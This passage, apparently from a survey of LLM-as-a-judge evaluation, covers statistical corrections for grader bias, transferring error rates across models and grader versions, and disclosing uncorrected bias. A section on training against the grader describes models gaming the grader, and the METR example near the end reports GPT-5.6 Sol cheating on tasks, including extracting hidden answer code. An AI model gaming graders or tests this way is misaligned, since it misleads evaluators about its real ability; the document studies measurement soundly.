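An evaluator can make the coefficient identifiable by writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and requiring both to have the same quality. Xu and colleagues call this paired rendering. When the grader compares the two versions, their qualities cancel and only the bias and the position term remain.

Suppose the elaborate version wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.62. Half their sum is the bias coefficient, 1.0, and half their difference is the position term, 0.38. The evaluator can now correct comparisons between different answers. If an elaborate answer beats a terse one 79% of the time once position effects are removed, its log-odds are 1.3. Subtracting the bias coefficient leaves 0.3, which is a 57% chance of winning.

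The table shows how much the fit changed when Xu and colleagues varied c within one unit of its estimate. They analysed the same verdicts twice, first with a separate quality for each version and then with a shared one.

| Pieces of content | Comparisons per set | Separate qualities | Shared quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
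| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

The verdicts are the same in both columns, so all the extra information comes from assuming that the two versions are equally good. That assumption was reasonable here because the added clauses had no content. People can check it by reading the texts, which the evaluator wrote, whereas the verdicts can't show whether long answers are better in general.

The prior can still distort the estimate. With 40 pieces of content, a weak prior on the qualities moved c by 0.09 on average from the value the data alone supported, and a strong prior moved it by 0.66. The evaluator should therefore keep the prior weak or omit it.

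Writing two versions of only a subset of answers is enough to estimate c, provided that the grader's bias is the same for the remaining answers. The kind of lengthening also has to match. GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborate version when the content was equal, but it marked down answers padded with obvious filler, so a coefficient estimated from one kind of lengthening would have the wrong sign for the other.

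Real answers are harder to rewrite than lists of facts about the Moon. An LLM asked to shorten an answer may also change its tone or drop a caveat. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring which attributes affect reward model scores, uses a second rewrite to offset such side effects. The LLM changes an attribute, such as length, and then changes it back. If the final version scores differently from the original, the rewriting has altered something else that affects the score.

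### Letting trusted labels decide

When the evaluator can't render answers twice, a few pairs with trusted labels can show whether the correction helps. Xu and colleagues propose applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the raw ranking does.

Suppose the evaluator has 20 labelled pairs. The raw ranking agrees with 14 and the corrected one with 17, so the gate turns the correction on. Only the pairs on which the rankings disagree affect this decision. If they disagree on five pairs and the corrected ranking is right on four, this is weak evidence, because a useless correction would do at least that well about 19% of the time. Labelling only pairs on which the rankings disagree is more efficient.

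The researchers tested the gate on 60 sets of answers with five graders, drawing the labelled pairs 100 times for each set. The elaboration was irrelevant to quality in some sets and a legitimate sign of quality in others.

| Labelled pairs | Correction on when it should be | Wrongly turned on, out of 6,000 decisions | Recall where elaboration was irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 | 0.67 |
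| 10 | 34% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 0.74 |

With ten or more labels, the gate never turned on a harmful correction. But the 6,000 decisions come from only 60 sets, so the true share of sets with such an error could be as high as 6%, or 11.5% with five labels. Even with 40 labels, the gate also left the correction off in 41% of the cases where it should have been on, and recall was 0.76, compared with 0.85 when the correction was always on.

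These low rates suggest that the experiment used a stricter rule than the stated one. With only five labels, the two rankings will often tie, and a rule of "at least as well" would then turn the correction on. An evaluator who wants similar protection should leave the correction off when the rankings tie.

Forty labels from a strong LLM cost about $0.14, ten times the $0.014 cost of the cheap grader's own comparisons. Spread over 100 sets of similar answers, the labels would add only about 10% to the total cost. By the paper's calculation, the gated cheap grader costs 1.8 times less than GPT-5.1 even for a single set. However, that calculation uses a recall of 0.89 for the cheap grader, which GPT-4o-mini reached at its best number of comparisons with the correction always on rather than gated.

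Human labels would cost far more, but they are worth considering because a strong LLM may share the preference in question. Its labels would then favour the raw ranking, and the gate would leave the bias in place.

### Hidden biases shared by several graders

Paired rendering and the gate both require the evaluator to name the suspected bias. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove biases that nobody has named, using only the scores that several graders gave to the same answers. They assume that the scores reflect each answer's hidden quality and one or more hidden confounders, such as a preference for longer answers that many graders share.

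CARE starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how closely two graders' scores vary together after accounting for all the other graders. It splits this matrix into two parts. The first has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular graders, such as two versions of the same model. The second represents a few hidden factors that each affect many graders.

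CARE-SVD, the version for rating scales, treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and gives more weight to graders that reflect it strongly. CARE-Tensor, the version for right-or-wrong verdicts and preferences, divides the graders into three groups with no direct links between them. It then examines how the three groups' scores vary together, which can reveal hidden states that comparing graders in pairs cannot.

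CARE-SVD faces another version of the trade between quality and bias. Suppose quality and length are unrelated and vary equally. In one case, graders A and B both reward quality, but A also rewards length and B penalizes it just as strongly. In another, A responds only to quality and B only to length. With suitable scaling, the two graders' scores are uncorrelated and equally spread out in both cases. An evaluator should average the graders in the first case and ignore B in the second, but cannot tell from the scores which case applies. Shin and Sala (2026), who both also worked on CARE, prove the general version of this result for normally distributed scores in *VoirDire*.

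CARE-SVD avoids the problem by making three assumptions. The first is that the hidden factors have no direct links to each other and differ in strength. The second is that the graders' sensitivities to any two factors are at right angles, meaning that the products of each grader's two sensitivities sum to zero across graders. The third is that quality is the strongest factor.

The right-angle assumption is hard to reconcile with the bias that worries evaluators most, a preference for length shared by the whole panel. If every grader rewards both quality and length, all the products are positive and cannot add up to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from the assumption cause only small errors, but a shared preference for length may be a large departure.

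The assumption about the strongest factor is also uncertain. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten small graders shared so many mistakes that their votes carried about as much information as those of 3.5 independent graders. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, a set of labelled answer pairs. Those three graders were right on 91–93% of the pairs, so quality probably explained most of their agreement. On a set of safety preferences, their average accuracy was only 71% and their error correlation was 0.60, so the assumption is much less reliable there.

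CARE often did well in practice. Zhao and colleagues tested it with 11 to 20 small graders on 12 data sets. On all six data sets that used rating scales, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than four other ways of combining scores. The headline 26.8% reduction is relative to a majority vote on one data set, where the error fell from 0.851 to 0.623. A plain average of the graders had an error of 0.686 there, so CARE-SVD improved on averaging by about 9%.

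One of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate method on five of the six data sets with right-or-wrong verdicts or preferences. But the evaluator has to pick the right version. On a set of human preferences from Reddit, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a plain average and 54.3% for CARE-SVD. The experiments also used some labels, because the researchers chose the method's settings with labelled validation data, 15% of the total.

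An evaluator can partly test whether quality and bias have been separated, without labels, by adding an artificial grader. Zhao and colleagues added two simple programs, sensitive to length or certain keywords, to a panel that also included two people. One program dominated the second hidden factor, and Gemma-3-1B also responded strongly to it. The people and most of the stronger LLMs responded mainly to the first factor. This is good evidence that the second factor was a preference for length, but it can't show that the first reflected only quality.

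Checking whether the strongest factor is quality requires labels. When the researchers compared each factor with human scores, the strongest one matched them best on all six rating data sets, although two of the data sets had no other usable factor. In simulated data where a confounder dominated, CARE-SVD fell to nearly chance accuracy. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but it was given the correct grouping of the graders and a few labels to identify which component was quality, information that an evaluator may not have. An evaluator with even a small labelled set can check whether CARE's scores agree with the labels better than a plain average does.

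Shin and Sala replace CARE's assumptions with a version of paired rendering for whole panels of graders. An LLM or a program rewrites some answers to change their length or formatting while trying to preserve their quality, and the same graders score both versions. The differences show which patterns of scores change with style. The method then shrinks those patterns and favours combinations of graders whose scores separate the answers well but change little under the rewrites.

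This approach was more accurate than CARE on 11 of 12 data sets. On restaurant reviews rated from one to five stars, the average error fell from 0.69 to 0.51. The approach can remove only the biases that the rewrites target, and the researchers still used labelled validation data to choose which kinds of rewrite to keep.

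## Checking that a correction holds for another model, task or grader version

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators want to measure a grader's errors once and reuse the result. But the grader's error rate can change when the tested model, the task or the grader version changes. A reused correction can then make a score less accurate than the raw score.

### Reusing one model's error rates

Shared calibration assumes that the grader's rate of passing wrong answers is the same for every tested model, and so is its rate of failing correct ones. The models may still differ in how often they are right. The assumption fails if, for example, one model's mistakes sound more convincing than another's.

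Suppose models A and B are each right half the time. The grader passes 90% of both models' correct answers, but fails 70% of A's wrong answers and only 50% of B's.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Raw pass rate | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Both corrected with B's error rates | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
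| Each corrected with its own error rates | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Using the grader's error rates on either model's answers to correct both models' scores widens the false gap between them. With shared rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected gap equal to the raw gap divided by Youden's J, which is 0.6 on A's answers and 0.4 on B's. Dividing by J is right when an imperfect grader has shrunk a real gap, but it enlarges a false gap by the same factor.

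Fiedler derives the resulting error in a single model's score:

bias = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Here θ is the model's true accuracy, each difference is the model's own rate minus the borrowed one, and J is calculated from the borrowed rates. Using A's rates for B gives [0 − 0.5 × (−0.2)]/0.6, or about 17 points.

PPI++ normally avoids the problem because it uses labels on each model's own answers. If an evaluator uses labels on another model's answers instead, the only weight that can remove the bias is 1/J, and Fiedler shows that PPI++ with this weight is the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

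### Comparing J between models

Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, the grader's J on each model's answers and the difference between the models' J values (ΔJ). When J is low, the correction magnifies any mistake in the error rates. When ΔJ is far from zero, the grader separates right from wrong answers better for one model than for the other.

His simulations compare two models, A and B, whose true accuracies differ by five points. In one series, the grader's J was 0.05 higher on B's answers than on A's. Even at moderate values of J, this small difference made the shared correction's 95% intervals miss the true gap too often, and they missed it more often as J fell.

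In the other series, J stayed at 0.3 on A's answers (sensitivity and specificity both 65%) and rose on B's. Once the gap (ΔJ) reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the truth less often. Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates avoided much of the bias but gave imprecise estimates. PPI++ with each model's own labels kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

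However, ΔJ can be zero even when it is unsafe to correct one model's score with another's error rates. Suppose the grader is more lenient on all of model B's answers, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 65%, compared with 90% and 70% on model A's. J is 0.6 for both models. If B is right half the time, its pass rate is 65%, and correcting it with A's error rates gives 58% instead of 50%. The higher sensitivity and lower specificity cancel in ΔJ, but both raise B's score. An evaluator should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

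### A case study with known answers

Fiedler then tested the corrections on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, so each model's true accuracy is known. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and judged whether it led to the correct answer.

The calibration set was a random third of the questions. The shared correction applied the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models, as an evaluator might do after labelling an existing model's answers and then testing a new one. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points. PPI++ uses the same total number of labels as the shared correction, and separate Rogan–Gladen uses twice as many.

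| Subject, grader | J on Gemma 3 / Qwen | True | Raw | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 / 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
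| Law, Mistral | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.39 / 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.37 / 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores in all eight comparisons. The worst case was biology with Mistral Large as the grader. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better, but it appeared 12.7 points behind on the raw scores and 33.0 points behind after the shared correction (95% interval −49.3 to −19.4).

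Both graders accepted about 75% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers and at least 97% of Qwen's. Because both graders show the same pattern, the cause may be how Gemma 3 wrote its answers. The prompt also required accurate and sufficient reasoning, so a grader could justifiably reject an answer with the right letter but weak reasoning. Some of the rejections counted as errors may therefore reflect a mismatch between the prompt and the answer key.

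The intervals for ΔJ clearly excluded zero in biology, a warning sign, but all included zero in the other three subjects. Checking the error rates separately would have revealed more. In engineering, Mistral Large marked 80% of Qwen's wrong answers as wrong but only 64% of Gemma 3's. This difference was clear, but a small opposite change in sensitivity partly offset it in ΔJ. By the bias formula, these rates inflate Gemma 3's score by at least 12 points, whatever its true accuracy. With Gemma 4 as the grader, however, neither rate differed clearly between the models in math or law, yet the shared correction still missed by 6 points in math and 11 in law.

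PPI++ was closer to the truth than the raw scores in six of the eight comparisons. In the other two, the raw scores were right by luck. Mistral Large marked 72% of Gemma 3's law answers and 70% of Qwen's as correct, when the actual figures were 33% and 31%. Both rates were about 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled when the two models were compared. PPI++ estimated each model's accuracy to within five points.

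PPI++ failed in biology, where it identified the right winner but estimated the lead at three times its true size. With Mistral Large as the grader, the PPI++ interval ran from +5.9 to +23.7, which excludes the true lead of +4.8. Doubling the labels narrowed the interval to between +9.0 and +19.5 but didn't move it much closer to the true lead. When a grader is this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled questions, so the calibration set may by chance have favoured Gemma 3. Fiedler advises seriously doubting every estimate in such a case.

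The study shows that shared calibration can fail in an ordinary evaluation, even when the interval is narrow. It covers only one pair of small models and four subjects, so we can't infer from it how often such failures occur in general.

### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for anyone who reports results from an LLM grader:

1. State the target quantity, whether the scores are raw or corrected, and which correction and calibration design produced them.
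2. Distinguish the score of a single model from a comparison between models.
3. State the size of the calibration set and whether the models share it, and justify any sharing.
4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of randomness they include. When resampling a comparison, keep both models' results on each question together.
5. Give the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
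6. For a comparison, also give ΔJ with its interval.
7. Weaken the claim if these figures look bad, instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

The sixth item would be safer if it also asked for the differences in sensitivity and specificity, since these can cancel in ΔJ.

### Why Rogan–Gladen can also be robust

The case study is compatible with the simulations by Lee and colleagues, in which Rogan–Gladen still worked when the mix of right and wrong answers changed. Lee and colleagues vary the tested model's accuracy but hold the grader's error rates fixed, while Fiedler lets the error rates change. The simulation result therefore applies to a model that differs from A only in being right more often, but not to model B, whose wrong answers pass more often.

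Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change the error rates. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining the results.

Suppose the grader fails 80% of short wrong answers but only 40% of long ones. Three quarters of A's answers are short and three quarters of B's are long, which produces the specificities of 70% and 50% in the first example. If B is right half the time at both lengths, its pass rate is 55% on short answers and 75% on long ones. Correcting each pass rate with A's error rates for that length gives 50% for both lengths, which removes the false gap.

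This works only if length fully explains the difference and each group has enough labels. Of 100 wrong answers from A, only 25 would be long, and J for long answers is just 0.3, so the correction for that group would be very imprecise.

### A new grader version

Sunkavalli's audit found large changes in severity between versions of the same grader. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how such a change affects individual scores by comparing the ratings that old and new versions of three open models gave the same machine-learning research proposals. The last column gives the turnover in the top 30% beyond what two runs of a single version would produce.

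| Version change | Average shift | Share of the top 30% that changed | Turnover beyond repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear shift | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 standard deviations more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

A new severity estimate could correct most of Qwen's average shift but not Gemma's, because the new Gemma version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. For both models, the best linear conversion between old and new scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals a single score, so no conversion could recover their order.

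Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grader calls before switching to a new grader version. Both versions rate 48 proposals, some with known flaws. If more than half of the new version's scores are identical, or if it barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, the evaluator should not use it. If the ranking of proposals differs more between versions than between repeat runs, the evaluator should rescore everything or keep the old version. If only the average score has changed, recalibration is enough.

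They set the thresholds after seeing their main results, then applied them unchanged to the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The audit found that the new version was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations and recommended recalibration, but it understated the problem. On a larger set of proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 12.5% in the audit. Recalibration reduced the disagreement to 19%.

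A provider can also change a grader without telling anyone. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) keeps a fixed set of human-labeled answers and has the current grader rescore one at regular intervals. These anchor answers never change, so only a change in the grader can systematically move the gap between its scores and the labels.

Checking that gap repeatedly with an ordinary significance test is unreliable. In Li's experiments, a test at the 5% level, rerun after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead multiplies the evidence from each score into a running total that starts at 1. If the grader stays the same, the total has an expected value of 1 and at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks it. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, and correctly identified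 a stricter grading prompt as the cause in 110 of 120.

Fixed anchors cannot show that an unchanged grader does worse on new kinds of answers. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this problem judge drift and finds that revising the grader's prompt can restore its performance. It also warns that a revision can introduce errors on cases the grader used to handle well, so an evaluator who revises the prompt has to measure the error rates again.

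### A new task

Even within one task, a correction is reliable only if the labelled sample resembles the rest of the data. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* estimates the share of a job site's poor recommendations that could be addressed with information its system could already represent. An LLM put the share at 56.4% across about 4,000 records. Correcting this with human checks of about 100 records raised the estimate to 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. Even that wide interval depends on the sample being representative. If specificity were ten points lower on the full set than in the sample, the corrected figure would be 59%.

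Moving a correction to a different task is riskier. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied graders that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted a correction to these probabilities on one task and applied it to another, using eight tasks that ranged from mathematics to summarisation. The table shows how often the corrected probabilities were less accurate than the raw ones across the 448 transfers in the main experiment.

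| Correction | Fitted on the old task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, which adjusts two numbers | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, which adjusts one number | 13% | 9% |

New labels helped both methods, but the simpler method was much safer to transfer. Stronger graders did not remove the risk. Among four newer graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from the old task made results worse in 55% of transfers, probably because their raw probabilities needed less correction.

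Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in the tested model's accuracy between the tasks was only weakly associated with these failures, and the association nearly vanished when a different model wrote the answers. They also tried to certify failures statistically, but even with 1,024 labels from the new task, they detected only 13% of the harmful cases. A few labels were more useful for refitting the correction than for deciding whether the old one still worked.

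Each transfer had only 24 test answers, all written by very small models, so the percentages are rough. The experiments corrected individual probabilities instead of an overall pass rate, but both kinds of correction assume a stable relation between the grader's output and the truth.

### Training against the grader

Training a model to score higher with a grader rewards every answer that passes, including wrong ones. The model can raise its score by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that the grader misses. The second way lowers the grader's specificity on that model's answers.

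Suppose a model gives 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, and the grader passes 45 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. After training, the model still gives 50 correct answers, but the grader passes 20 more of the wrong ones. The raw score rises from 60% to 80%. Correcting both scores with the old error rates gives a rise from 50% to 83%, so the correction makes the false improvement look larger.

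Correcting for one known preference does not prevent this, as length-controlled AlpacaEval showed. Zhang and Yang tested a milder form of pressure by having a model revise proposals over six rounds in response to a grader. They found no clear gain over generic revision, but with only 20 pairs, the comparison could not rule out a small effect. Revising a text also gives a model far less opportunity to learn a grader's weaknesses than training does. Afrin and Shihab cite separate work that tests for gaming by making changes that should not affect the score.

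### The checks in order

The evaluator should first measure the grader's error rates on each model's answers. A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the same error rates can be used for both models. If the grader fails 70% of 50 wrong answers from each of two models, the difference in specificity has a margin of error of 18 points. For a model that is right half the time, with a J of 0.6, a difference that large would bias the corrected accuracy by 15 points. An evaluator who already has labels for a random sample of each model's answers will usually do better to use those labels directly in PPI++.

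Next, the evaluator compares the corrected score with trusted labels that were not used in the correction. Suppose people accept 50 of 100 randomly chosen answers from model B, but the correction based on the grader's error rates for model A gives 67%. If those error rates were estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the test has 1,000 answers, the 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. The gap is larger than the margin, so the evaluator should reject the correction for model B. A 10-point gap would have been inconclusive.

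With enough labels, the evaluator can also check interval coverage by repeating the correction on many random splits of the labels and counting how often the 95% interval contains the human result. Lee and colleagues did this on Chatbot Arena, but their calibration and test answers came from the same source. To check a correction shared across models, the evaluator should calibrate on one model's answers and test the interval on another's.

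The evaluator can then test the whole procedure on a comparison with a known answer. Comparing two different models on questions with an answer key is a better test than comparing a model with itself, which is too easy because the error rates are the same on both sides. In Fiedler's math example, the models were 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction with Mistral Large failed because its interval, from −15.6 to −3.0, excluded that difference. The evaluator should also check each model's score, because large errors can cancel in the difference, as they did in the law example.

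The evaluator sets a date for recalibration and lists the events that would require it sooner: a new grader version or prompt, a new task, or a tested model trained on the grader's verdicts. A fixed set of answers may need no new labels until the grader changes, but a live product needs them regularly because its users and their questions can change while the grader stays the same.

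## Disclosing a bias instead of correcting it

An evaluator whose correction fails these checks still has a raw score and good reason to think that score is biased. The usual fallback is to publish the score with a warning, and how much the warning helps depends on how specific it is.

### Four levels of disclosure

Suppose again that a grader passes 600 of a model's 1,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 more answers from the same model, the grader passes 90 of the 100 that people accept and 30 of the 100 that they reject. The evaluator could disclose the problem at four levels.

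| What the evaluator discloses | Example | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the bias | "LLM graders can misjudge answers" | Nothing about the score |
| Its direction | "The score is probably too high" | True accuracy is probably below 60% |
| Its size | "The grader passed 90 of 100 correct answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones" | True accuracy is about 50%, give or take ten points |
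| The data | Every verdict and label, with each answer's length and topic | About 50%, give or take six points, with separate results by length and topic |

Knowing only the direction of a bias is enough for some decisions. If a model's score of 60% is too high, the model falls short of a 70% requirement, but readers can't tell whether it meets a 50% requirement. The direction applies only to this score, because the same grader would underrate a much stronger model.

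Counts disclose the size of a bias better than a statement such as "about ten points too high". A reader can subtract ten points from a score of 60%, but needs the counts to calculate how uncertain the result is. The evaluator should also say how they chose the labelled answers, since PPI requires a random sample.

A reader with the full data can try a different correction or check whether the grader is less reliable on one topic. But publishing the questions and answers may let developers train future models on them. The evaluator can instead release only the verdicts, labels, lengths and topics. Readers can then repeat the correction, but they can't check the labels without the text.

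### How metrologists handle a known bias

In metrology, the science of measurement, the normal response to a known bias is to correct it. NIST, the US standards institute, assumes in its measurement guidelines that a laboratory tries to identify every systematic effect and corrects each one that significantly influences the result. The uncertainty of each correction then becomes part of the result's total uncertainty.

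Suppose an evaluator suspects that answer length affects a score by up to three points but doesn't know in which direction. The best correction is zero, but that correction is still uncertain. If every value from −3 to +3 is equally likely, the correction's standard uncertainty is 3/√3, or 1.7 points. Combining this with the raw score's standard error of 1.5 points gives √(1.7² + 1.5²) = 2.3 points. The score doesn't change, but its 95% margin grows from 3.0 to about 4.6 points.

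When the direction and size are known, widening the interval without moving the score leaves the estimate in the wrong place. *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects* (2019) points out that the GUM, the international guide to measurement uncertainty, doesn't recommend an uncertainty for an uncorrected estimate. It discusses a common choice:

uncertainty of the raw score = √(uncertainty of the corrected score² + (corrected score − raw score)²)

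In the example, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 50% with a standard error of 5.2 points. An evaluator who reports 60% instead should therefore attach an uncertainty of √(5.2² + 10²), or 11.3 points. This is more than twice the corrected score's uncertainty and over seven times the raw score's apparent uncertainty of 1.5 points. The formula assumes that the corrected score is the best available estimate, which is doubtful when the correction is very imprecise.

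Laboratories sometimes leave a significant bias uncorrected. Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, says it is difficult to give clear guidance for such cases. For "recovery", the share of a substance that a method detects, it says a laboratory can do nothing, report the recovery separately with the uncertainties, or include the bias in the uncertainty of the result. Reporting recovery separately is like publishing a pass rate with the grader's error rates, and it lets readers make the correction themselves.

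### Assigning a range to an unknown error rate

Epidemiologists often can't measure a bias directly. If people misreport how much they smoke, for example, researchers may have no better record to check against. They can then use quantitative bias analysis to calculate how a study's result would change under different plausible error rates.

According to *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, researchers can't get these error rates from the observed data. They have to choose values or ranges in advance, usually from outside sources such as validation studies. Lash, Fox and colleagues argue in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* that writing down each source of error and assigning numbers to it also counters people's tendency to be overconfident in their results.

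An evaluator can do the same with a grader. In the bounding example from the first section, the pass rate is 60% and the grader's sensitivity is 90%, but the evaluator knows only that its specificity lies between 60% and 80%. The correction formula gives:

- Specificity of 60%: (0.60 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 40%
- Specificity of 70%: (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 50%
- Specificity of 80%: (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 57%

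The true accuracy is therefore between 40% and 57%, before allowing for random error. The raw score of 60% is outside this range, so publishing it with a note about leniency would give readers a figure that is too high under the evaluator's own assumptions.

The evaluator can also work out what specificity would change a decision. The model meets a 50% accuracy requirement only if the specificity is at least 70%, so a few more labelled wrong answers might be enough to tell whether it does. The model would miss a 70% accuracy requirement at any specificity, because even if the grader never passed a wrong answer, a 60% pass rate would mean a true accuracy of 0.60/0.90, or 67%.

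Random error and uncertainty about sensitivity both widen the range. With 1,000 answers, the pass rate has a margin of error of three points, which widens the range to about 34–61%. If sensitivity could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, the range would be 36–62% even without random error.

When comparing two models, the evaluator also has to say whether the grader's error rates are the same for both. Suppose model A has a pass rate of 60% and model B has 66%. If the grader's specificity is the same for both, B leads by between 9 and 12 points. If it can differ between the models, B could be anywhere from 5 points behind to 26 points ahead.

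Some values in a range may be more plausible than others. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes on head scans, had the radiologists' agreed verdicts but not their separate readings. The researchers therefore recalculated the software's accuracy for nine combinations of assumed error rates in those verdicts. They then drew 50,000 pairs of error rates from probability distributions, discarded those that gave impossible results and reported the share that remained. If few pairs had remained, the assumptions would have fit the data poorly.

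In the grader example, if every specificity from 60% to 80% is equally likely, the middle 95% of the results run from 41% to 57%. If values near 70% are more likely and the probability falls steadily to zero at 60% and 80%, the middle 95% run from 43% to 56%. The narrower range comes entirely from the added assumption, so the evaluator should state that assumption and publish the full range too.

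### Cases where evaluators published several values

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

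| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts, with four legitimate successes, three legitimate failures and three cases of cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 4/7, or 57%, if the evaluator discards those attempts. Discarding them assumes that the model would have succeeded legitimately on those three tasks at the same 57% rate, which overstates its ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do. For Sol, discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

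The three figures are not strict bounds on what Sol can do legitimately. Every rule counts undetected cheating as a success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. To correct the score, METR would need to know how often it missed cheating and how Sol would have done without cheating. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks.

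OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

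| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with features its own developer designed for it. Because the two scores measure different things, neither is a biased version of the other. The difference between them ranges from 36 to 81 points depending on the reasoning effort, so there is no fixed harness effect to subtract.

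The test conditions were in dispute before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, attributed Sol's low scores to a harness that did not retain the model's reasoning or condense long conversations. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses and clearly label the conditions.

### Whether readers allow for a disclosed bias

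ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores and all the results above on launch day, but many readers saw only the higher score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harness. This is only one episode, but it shows that an evaluator's full disclosure may not reach people who read about the result elsewhere.

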